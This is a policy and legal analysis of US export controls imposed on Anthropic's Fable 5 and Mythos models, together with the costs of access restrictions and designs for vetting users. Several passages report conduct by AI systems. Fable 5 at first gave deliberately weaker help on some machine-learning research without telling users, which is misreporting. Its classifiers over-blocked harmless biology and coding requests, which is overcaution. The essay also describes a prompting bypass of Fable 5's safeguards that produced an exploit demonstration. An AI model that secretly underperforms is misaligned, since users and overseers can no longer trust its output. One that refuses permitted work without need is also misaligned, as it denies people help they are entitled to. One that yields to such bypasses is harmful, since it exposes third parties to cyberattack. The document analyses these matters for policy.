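The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

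Anthropic's main defense was that weaker models could do the same. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic argued that the researchers had only unlocked requests in a "safety margin," probably harmless ones that its classifiers block as a precaution. In its view, the method gave access to routine defensive work but not to any of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

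Administration officials described a much more serious problem. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. A source close to Anthropic told the outlet that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The source also said Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

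Officials may also have had concerns they did not raise with Anthropic. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which could have let an adversary distill the model. That report had a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

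Anthropic's account is better supported than the government's. Anthropic named the models it compared, which lets others repeat its tests. Over 80 executives from the cybersecurity industry also argued in an open letter that the government had exaggerated the danger. But the comparison covers only the flaws described in Amazon's report. It can't show what a more skilled attacker might have obtained with the same method, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer. The government has not published evidence that the bypass went further.

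Even if Anthropic's tests were right, whether they should have settled the matter depends on what the controls are for. Hoefer distinguishes between restricting a model only if it adds to what an adversary could already do and restricting any model with a sensitive capability. A serious argument for the second approach is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. But that approach would also have covered GPT-5.5, and Commerce reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities.

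That difference in treatment led some critics to suspect a political motive. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk. These events make the suspicion reasonable but do not prove it.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. It also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating the severity of such bypasses. The draft scores a bypass on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If a scale like this had been in place in June, the two sides could have used the same criteria to argue about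 how serious the bypass was.

### The "is informed" letter and the provisions behind it

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, and BIS doesn't have to publish a draft rule or invite comments first. BIS had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the House committee that no other department had reviewed the Anthropic letter and that none had to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review license applications.

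Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Commerce cited. The first, 15 CFR 744.22(b) in the EAR, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert an item to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for this concern. But the firm knows of no earlier case of BIS using the provision to require a license for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

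The government could reply that diversion is by definition indirect. A Chinese agency might work through a user in Portugal, so a ban limited to Chinese users would be easy to evade. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost any item that a hostile military wanted.

The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order in *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked, among other things, whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the same section requires before the government identifies an emerging technology.

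Both provisions also apply only if there has been an export of some kind. Without one, the government has no power under these rules, however dangerous it considers the model.

### Weights, outputs and remote use

Lutnick's letter covered both exports abroad and deemed exports, which are "releases" of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Releasing technology means revealing it, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access is not a release.

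A foreign national can receive different things from the same model. Suppose a Canadian engineer is working in Seattle on a temporary visa. If Anthropic employs her and she copies the model's weights, she has the technology itself, and Anthropic has probably released it to her. If she is a customer who asks Fable to summarize a lease, she receives only the summary. If she asks for code to break into a server and the safeguards fail, the answer might contain information that export law controls.

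| What the foreign person gets | Whom a control would mainly affect | Fit with export law |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The developer's foreign employees, because users never receive the weights | Good |
| A particular output | Users whose answers contain information needed to make or use a controlled item | Arguable, and only for some outputs |
| Remote use of the model | Every foreign user | Poor, because BIS has long treated remote use of hosted software as a service |

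Three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, support the last row. Under these opinions, a company that lets a foreigner use software hosted on a US server isn't exporting the software, as long as the foreigner can't download the program and receives no code or controlled technology. Industry has relied on the opinions for years, and they were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

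*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the government's authority "facially plausible." The case for controlling the models' weights is clearest, but such a control would mostly affect Anthropic's own foreign staff, perhaps including researchers it needed to fix the problem. The models' outputs provide a broader basis for the order. If export law covers tools for cyberattacks, it arguably also covers an answer that explains how to build or use one. Commerce could then defend a complete ban on foreign users as a precaution, but only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block such answers, so the legal question would depend on the factual dispute about the bypass.

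Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. A Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code, so it would take "a considerable stretch" to call an exchange of messages a release of the model. The essay uses an analogy to ordinary software to address the objection that a user could distill the model from enough of its answers. The deemed-export rule covers sharing source code, the version programmers write and read, with a foreigner in the United States. It excludes object code, the version a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make remote access controlled when the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make object code controlled.

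The analogy is good but imperfect. A programmer who reverse-engineers object code has the whole program to work on, while a distiller has only what the model's answers reveal. That difference favors Anthropic. But distillers have shown they can copy useful skills at a large scale, and the object-code rule was not written with anything similar in mind.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have used an exception for software that a company has already disseminated widely. This argument seems weaker, because the many people who could use Fable never had a copy of it.

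Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rozenshtein also thinks it is "far from clear" that remote use is an export. His best argument for the government concerned dangerous outputs, but he wrote on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter. The letter required a license for the two models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their outputs would help someone make. Based on the published text, the order appears to control remote use, where the legal authority is weakest.

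### The lawsuit and the bill in Congress

Legion LegalTech, a US company that built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23 in federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to vacate the order and, according to The Next Web (2026), signaled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials," which a separate law on economic sanctions protects.

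Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, before any known ruling. The government can now argue that a court has nothing left to undo. Legion's best reply would be that Lutnick expressly kept the option of reimposing the controls. Unless a judge accepts that argument, the main legal question will probably stay open until the next order.

Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled US technology. The House passed the bill in January 2026. Critics of the Anthropic order cite it as evidence that BIS lacked this power in June, since Congress would hardly need to grant a power the bureau already had. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because lawmakers sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about existing law.

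The Remote Access Security Act was still pending in late June. In July, lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures aimed at China into the annual defense bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The act does not appear to have been one of them.

### The November rule on remote use of chips

BIS faced a similar problem with computing power. A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could rent them in a Malaysian data center, and under the 2009 opinion the rental was not an export. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of this gap. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same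 applies if the data center serves companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance," BIS's measure of chip power. That equals the power of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among linked data centers.

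The rule still controls the shipment of a physical chip, and it covers remote use as a forbidden purpose for that chip. It does not treat renting a chip as an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule narrows the old position on remote access without entirely overturning it. Commerce could not easily use the same method for a model that runs in the United States, because there is no shipment to attach a condition to.

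The rule is also much easier to obey than the June order. A data center can usually find out where a corporate customer has its headquarters, and it has far fewer customers to check than a chatbot has users. The supplier is responsible for what it knows, and export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge. Data centers that already served the affected companies have 90 days to get a license. The rule is already in force, but BIS is taking public comments until January 19, 2027.

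An earlier rule, which BIS issued in January 2026, set conditions for licensing some chip exports to China. One condition, listed in the Federal Register, is that the recipient use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

The November rule also formally removed the control list's only entry for AI model weights, the part of a model that fits export law best. The Biden administration had created the entry in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

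### Early access and "trusted partners"

On June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for early access to new models. A developer can give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who also get it early. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that the White House first planned a 90-day window and shortened it after industry leaders objected. The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models the framework covers.

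The order expressly rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement," but the letter to Anthropic imposed a license requirement under a different law. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that the Fable release would be the first test of the new framework.

OpenAI showed the government what its GPT-5.6 model could do before release. At the government's request, it then limited the model to a small group of vetted partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI described this as a short-term step and expected to offer the model more widely within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

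No public order compelled OpenAI to agree, but the request became public on June 26, while Fable was still offline. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next AI company to come forward under a voluntary framework. Kessler, who runs export controls, replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." The framework is not fully voluntary if he describes the alternative that way.

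Trusted partners under the executive order differ from vetted users in the companies' own programs. The partners get a model before the public does, and their advantage ends when the developer releases it. A security firm in Anthropic's program, by contrast, keeps access with looser safeguards for as long as it remains approved. The government also helps choose the partners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI decide most applications themselves.

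### A nationality rule without a nationality check

The order assumed that Anthropic could separate foreign nationals from everyone else. R Street notes that people did not have to give their nationality to open an account. An IP address shows at most a user's location, which is easy to disguise. Even an accurate location would not have shown whom the order covered, because it applied to a German visiting Chicago but not to an American living in Berlin.

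The shutdown casts doubt on R Street's argument that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Anthropic's servers were an excellent chokepoint, and the company cut off every user in the world within hours, but it had no way to decide whom to let back in.

Permanent residents could use the models whatever passport they held, so Anthropic would have needed proof of residence status as well as a passport check. Even the ID check in its cyber program accepts a driver's license, which usually doesn't show citizenship.

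Many people also use a model through their employer's software, without an account with Anthropic. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Greenberg Traurig warned businesses that they might have to control access through internal tools, automated agents and any other system that sent requests to the models. Each of these businesses would have had to sort its staff by nationality, and one that did so clumsily could have faced the kind of discrimination claim that General Motors settled in 2023.

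Companies that sell shares under Rule 506(c) know what evidence the SEC will accept. Lutnick gave Anthropic no list of acceptable evidence and no time to build a way to check users. Since an imperfect filter could bring a penalty even for an honest mistake, the only safe way to comply was to shut out everyone.

The June 26 letter replaced the nationality test with a list of organizations whose employees, including foreign ones, could use Mythos 5. Anthropic could apply this test because Mythos 5 had few users and Anthropic already knew who they were. A list would not have worked for Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Commerce lifted the order on Fable 5 without settling how anyone could check users' nationality. If Commerce imposed the same order again, Anthropic would probably have to switch the model off for everyone unless it had built such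 a check by then.

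## What restriction costs and what remains available without it

Every Fable 5 user lost access for more than two weeks in the June shutdown. Most losses from restriction attract less attention, such as when a laboratory drops an experiment or a doctor's question goes to a weaker model. Whether a restriction justifies these losses depends partly on how easily a malicious person can get what it blocks from another source.

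### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2002

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) made the best-known attempt to measure how much the select-agent rules hindered research, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the 2001 law that barred restricted persons and the 2002 law that extended the controls to possession. They counted papers, excluding reviews and others that the rules would not affect, and compared the counts with research funding recorded in two grant databases. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

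Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, gives their averages, from which the cost of each paper follows:

| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

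Research on *Klebsiella*, the unregulated bacterium, also became more expensive, so the laws can't explain the whole increase. If the cost per paper for anthrax and Ebola would have risen as much as it did for *Klebsiella* without the laws, the remaining increase is a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

Even the remainder is hard to blame on the rules alone. The anthrax letters led to new laws and a surge of research money at almost the same time. Some of that money probably went into developing vaccines and drugs, which requires expensive animal tests and produces few papers per dollar. Morse points out that the analysis did not consider the type of research or the cost of animal studies in high-containment laboratories. He worked for the CDC, which enforces the rules, and helped design their original version, but his objection is a good one.

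Scientists published more papers on both anthrax and Ebola each year after 2002, and more institutions took part, so the field does not appear to have collapsed. New researchers entered the field, although many soon left. Collaboration with foreign scientists declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. In interviews, most researchers reported more collaboration overall but complained that paperwork and transfer rules slowed it down.

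In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select-agent researchers had used research funds for security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules had affected their collaborations. Still, in a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, asked laboratories what they had given up because of select-agent rules. Some institutions had cut visiting-scientist programs to save on personnel checks, and others had stopped select-agent work altogether because of the expense and the slow vetting of new staff. The researchers spoke to too few people to estimate how common this was, and they found little or no data on indirect effects such as lost expertise.

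### Universities and export controls

Universities avoid most export licensing through the fundamental research exclusion. Under 15 CFR 734.8, the EAR do not cover technology that arises from fundamental research, whether basic or applied, if the researchers intend to publish it. A sponsor may review a draft to protect its own trade secrets or a patent, but the researchers generally lose the exclusion if they accept other limits on publishing.

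The exclusion covers research results but not everything the laboratory uses to produce them. A physics department can publish measurements made with a controlled infrared camera, but it may need a license before showing a foreign student the manufacturer's confidential design documents.

A university that accepts limits on publication may have to find out which of its students are foreign persons and keep some of them off the project. Many universities refuse such terms and may lose the contract. The Association of American Universities and the Council on Governmental Relations (2004) collected 138 examples of clauses that restricted publication or foreign participation, from 20 universities over about six months. The count does not show how much research the universities gave up. No well-known study of export controls measures output per dollar as Dias and colleagues did.

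### Investors who could not buy

The argument that investor rules deny people good returns relies mostly on data from large funds. Harris, Jenkinson and Kaplan (2014), in *Private Equity Performance*, found that the average US buyout fund, which buys whole companies, had beaten the stock market by more than 3% a year. Venture capital funds, which back young companies, beat it in the 1990s and fell behind in the 2000s. But these funds mostly served pension schemes and other institutions. A household that gained access would not necessarily get into the same funds or pay the same fees.

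Direct investment in start-ups is much riskier. In *Returns to Angel Investors in Groups*, Wiltbank and Boeker (2007) asked members of American angel-investor groups how 1,137 of their completed investments had turned out. The investors got back 2.6 times their money on average, but 52% of the investments lost money and 7% returned more than ten times the stake. Investors with good results may have been more willing to answer.

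Those figures help explain why wealth matters even to a knowledgeable investor. If each investment has an independent 7% chance of being a big winner, someone who can afford only five has about a 70% chance of picking no big winners. The average return is therefore a poor guide to what a small investor would receive.

The rules spare some excluded households a loss and deny others a gain, and nobody can observe what those households would have chosen. The effect on companies is easier to see. In July 2010, Congress stopped people from counting their main home toward accredited status, and the SEC wrote the change into its rules the following year. The economists Laura Lindsey and Luke Stein found less angel investment and fewer new firms in areas where more people lost that status.

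### Harmless requests that Fable blocked

Anthropic chose to launch Fable 5 with safeguards that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. A precise classifier is hard to build because useful medical research can look dangerous. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

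In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Fable could then help more often with laboratory results, symptoms and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists gained little. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, published the same month, offered academic laboratories a discount but kept biology and chemistry researchers on the less capable Opus models. The Life Sciences Verification Program has since let some of them apply for more access.

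The cybersecurity safeguards improved on September 1 with the release of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that let the public model search for software flaws. Requests to write exploits, test a system by attacking it or scan compiled programs still went to Opus.

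These percentages don't show how many harmless requests the safeguards still block. Averages also may not show that some users are affected more than others. The launch safeguards affected fewer than 5% of all sessions, but a virologist might have run into them every day.

Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If a legitimate user moves to a model with no safeguards, the restriction has prevented no misuse, and the user may lose the better model's help.

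Anthropic caused more anger when Fable 5 at first gave weaker help with some machine-learning research without telling users. *Behold Mythos!*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who called this "shockingly hostile." Anthropic soon changed the policy so that the model refuses openly or notifies the user that a weaker model has answered. A visible block still hinders researchers, but they can look for another tool and won't mistake a deliberately poor answer for the best the model can do.

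AI companies may be able to refuse fewer harmless requests without answering more of the dangerous ones. Marshall and colleagues cite a comparison of 32 models in which those that blocked more harmful prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. But they also cite a training method that reduced wrongful refusals without making the model less safe. Their benchmark includes 144 biology prompts that a model should always answer, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

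### People outside the programs

Vetting also causes delays. Anthropic's two-week target for Red Team Access is shorter than the several weeks an FBI check takes, but a company under attack may need help the same day. Independent researchers can't apply for Red Team Access.

Access also depended on location. In June, about 200 organizations in more than 15 countries belonged to Anthropic's partner program, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it initially offered the model only to a set of US organizations. The company said it was working with the US government to add others in the US and abroad.

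Foreign users still get some of a model's benefits while their access is delayed. If an American company uses Mythos to find a flaw in widely used software, the fix also protects a clinic in Nairobi that installs the update. But the clinic gets no such help with software written for the local health service, because no American company has a reason to scan it.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that restrictions will push poorer countries toward open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI program already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. Price and support for local languages also attract these customers, so it is hard to say how much American restrictions contribute. The June order probably strengthened the argument, since it showed that allied countries could lose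 a hosted model overnight.

RUSI also worries about access for the outside evaluators who test whether a model is safe. The EU's code of practice asks AI developers to give them "appropriate access" but does not define the term. An evaluator without enough access may miss weaknesses that a determined attacker would find.

### Published information and foreign suppliers

Export controls mostly stop applying once information is public. Under 15 CFR 734.7, the EAR do not cover published technology or software, except some encryption software. "Published" means that the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. An engineer needs no license to email a foreign colleague a chapter from a textbook on jet engines, because the colleague could buy the book.

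For goods, the government can conduct a foreign-availability review to determine whether buyers can get products of similar quality from outside the United States, in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. In 2015 the Commerce Department found that China had its own supply of certain machines for etching computer chips. An American trade association had requested the review because its members were losing sales to a Chinese manufacturer.

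The government can keep a control for national-security reasons even after it finds foreign availability, and it can try to persuade the foreign supplier's government to adopt a similar one. Allies' cooperation matters because a control that only one country applies can move business abroad. After Congress put commercial satellites under the strict ITAR rules in 1999, a European manufacturer advertised satellites without ITAR-controlled parts. The United States moved most commercial satellites back to the looser EAR in 2014.

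Anthropic made a similar argument in June when it reported that a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws as Fable 5. The short-lived US control on AI model weights also took availability into account. It exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. As open-weight models improved, fewer closed models would have needed a license.

### Pathogens outside the laboratory

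The select-agent rules exempt material that is no longer dangerous enough to justify them. A laboratory can ask the government to exclude a weakened (attenuated) strain or a less potent form of a toxin. Smith, Gangadharam and colleagues, in *Review of Requests to Exclude Attenuated Strains of Select Agents*, report that the CDC received 79 such requests from 2003 to 2017 and approved 60. Academic institutions submitted 80% of the requests. If anyone restores a strain's ability to cause disease, the rules apply to it again.

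Researchers can avoid some of the burden by using weakened strains, but removing a whole pathogen from the list is harder. *Trimming tiers* (2025) points out that the government has published no criteria for doing so, and calls the result a "regulatory one-way street."

The larger gap is that most of the pathogens exist in nature. Rambhia, Ribner and Gronvall (2011), in *Everywhere You Look*, searched 22 months of disease reports and found outbreaks caused by nearly all the human and animal pathogens on the list. The main exceptions included smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus, which no longer circulate. The rules don't cover a pathogen in its natural environment until someone collects it. The controls therefore matter most for viruses that survive only in laboratories or are hard to obtain from the wild.

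Synthetic biology weakens even that advantage. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had built horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. US rules cover synthetic genetic material that can produce an infectious select-agent virus, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) observes that they apply only to whole genomes, which leaves shorter dangerous sequences to other safeguards.

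The laboratory controls are still useful, because closing the easy route will stop some people and cause others to fail, even if an expert could find a way around it. Larry Wayne Harris had training in microbiology but ordered his plague bacteria from a catalog, presumably because that was easier than finding them in the wild. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo and seriously harmed nobody, because it used a harmless vaccine strain.

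### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the main alternative to restricted AI models. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of general capability.

Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On one of the institute's tests, a set of 70 tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model released four months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

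Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private results may be a better guide to unfamiliar work. *What comes next with open models*, in the newsletter Interconnects, gives a historical range of six to 18 months.

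If a lag of six to seven months continued, anyone could download a model with the hacking skills of November's Mythos 5.2 by about May or June 2027. That model might come with few safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

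A developer can't keep safeguards on a model after publishing its weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large open-weight model for less than $200 of computing.

Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, and no company or government can switch it off. Data-retention rules and the June order created problems for Anthropic's customers that open weights avoid, so tighter control of hosted models makes open ones more attractive.

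### What a few months buy

In cybersecurity, a few months can be enough to find and fix a flaw before attackers have an equally capable model. Suppose a vetted company needs 60 days to find a flaw with Mythos, and the software's developer needs another 45 to write a fix. If a comparable open-weight model appears 200 days after Mythos, users have 95 days to install the fix before then.

Many organizations will fix known flaws promptly, but some won't. The *Data Breach Investigations Report* (Verizon, 2024) found that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of a group of flaws that attackers were known to be using, and about 8% were still open after a year. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted British hospitals by exploiting a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier.

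Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw and may exploit it before users receive the fix. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a flaw that was already public. Weaker models can do this too. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were visible in Firefox's public code but had not yet reached users.

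A model can explain a published fix without being able to discover the flaw itself. The defenders' lead is therefore most useful before they publish the fix, and much less useful to an organization that installs updates slowly.

The same delay helps defenders less in biology because most defenses take longer to build. The first Covid-19 vaccines, developed far faster than any earlier vaccine, reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. A lag of four to seven months would have been too short even for them. Defenders also can't make a vaccine for a virus that nobody has designed yet, whereas a software company can repair a flaw before anyone attacks it.

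A six-month delay could still help governments and companies tighten DNA order screening, expand disease monitoring or stockpile masks. It also gives developers of open-weight models time to remove dangerous material from their training data. But many of these measures take years, and a developer unwilling to take them won't do so just because it has more time. If the harm could be a pandemic, a short delay is worth having but can't be the main defense.

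### Hosting and skill

A capable open-weight model does not give everyone the same power to cause harm. The largest models are too big for an ordinary laptop, so the user has to buy or rent powerful computers, or pay a hosting company to run the model. That company can check its customers and respond to complaints. These obstacles will stop some opportunists, but criminal gangs can afford to rent servers and governments can use their own.

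Skill may be a larger obstacle to attackers than access to a model. RUSI argues that the tools around a model and the user's skill still matter a great deal in cyberattacks. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets, but the group had built its own software to direct the work.

Marshall and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which beginners attempted virology-related laboratory procedures with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The models produced no statistically significant improvement overall, although there were signs of progress on some steps. So many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and the models are now more than a year out of date.

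Restrictions on the best closed models can still make an attack harder, because an attacker who has to use an older model needs more skill, time or money to get the same result. They hinder people who need a lot of help more than experts who could nearly manage without it. This benefit shrinks whenever a better open-weight model appears, while the burden on legitimate users continues for as long as the restrictions stay in place.

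## Designs for identity checks and access tiers at AI companies

How much a restriction burdens legitimate users depends partly on who vets them and how well the checks match the danger. Since 2023, researchers have published several designs for this vetting, mostly for biology. Some designs sort users into levels, while others sort tools, data or computing power.

### Vetting scientists through their institutions

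A company that runs a protein-design model can't reliably tell whether a new protein would be harmful. Software can compare it with known pathogens and toxins, but a truly new design may resemble none of them. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) therefore proposes relying less on judging outputs and more on knowing the user, as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules.

Under the plan, a scientist applies through a university, hospital, company or government laboratory instead of going directly to the AI company. The institution confirms the applicant's identity, job and reason for wanting the model. The AI company keeps a list of institutions it trusts and can set stricter requirements for them when a model is riskier. For a model that designs whole genomes, it might accept only institutions with a biosafety committee and a good compliance record. The AI company also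 refuses anyone on US government lists of sanctioned people and terrorist organizations, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.

The company then monitors use in two ways. Software screens each output and can hold back a suspicious one until a person has reviewed it. If a scientist working on influenza vaccines generated proteins that resemble the virus's own, the software might flag them, and the reviewer would release them. A user who had declared a study of mitochondrial genomes would have to explain the same result. The company also looks for patterns over time, such as repeated flags, but only a person can suspend an account.

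Most of this follows banking practice. Banks identify customers before opening an account, refuse people on sanctions lists and have staff review unusual transactions. The vouching is closer to the select-agent program, in which the laboratory decides who needs access. But the FBI also checks each person's fingerprints in that program, while Feldman and colleagues would normally leave individual vetting to the institution and suggest federal vetting only for the riskiest models.

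Visiting and independent researchers can take part if an institution sponsors them and accepts responsibility for them. Feldman and colleagues treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk. That seems unfair to people without connections, because a university may refuse just to avoid the work and responsibility.

### Matching the checks to the tool

Many AI tools for biology pose little danger, and checking all their users would waste effort. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, sort the tools into four risk levels. They wrote the framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The checks depend on the risk level and on whether the user downloads the model or uses a hosted copy:

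| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the model | Who may use a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | General model trained on many kinds of protein or gene sequences, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
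| 4 (high) | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on how variants behave | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

If an access rule requires only that users be identifiable and legitimate, an automated email or phone check and evidence of an affiliation are enough. If users must also have a reason to use the tool, they show a government ID or join a call, and provide evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications. If the rule requires a specific project, the developer looks at grant documents or contacts a colleague who knows the plans.

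Hosting lowers the requirement by one step because the developer can watch how people use the tool and keep its safeguards in place. This gives developers a reason to host, but it seems lenient for the most dangerous tools. A hosted model trained on high-risk pathogens could still produce a harmful design for someone whose project nobody had checked. DNA-synthesis companies, whose customer checks Carter and Butchello used as a model, are stricter, and often ask for a signature from the institution's biosafety officer when an order resembles a pathogen sequence.

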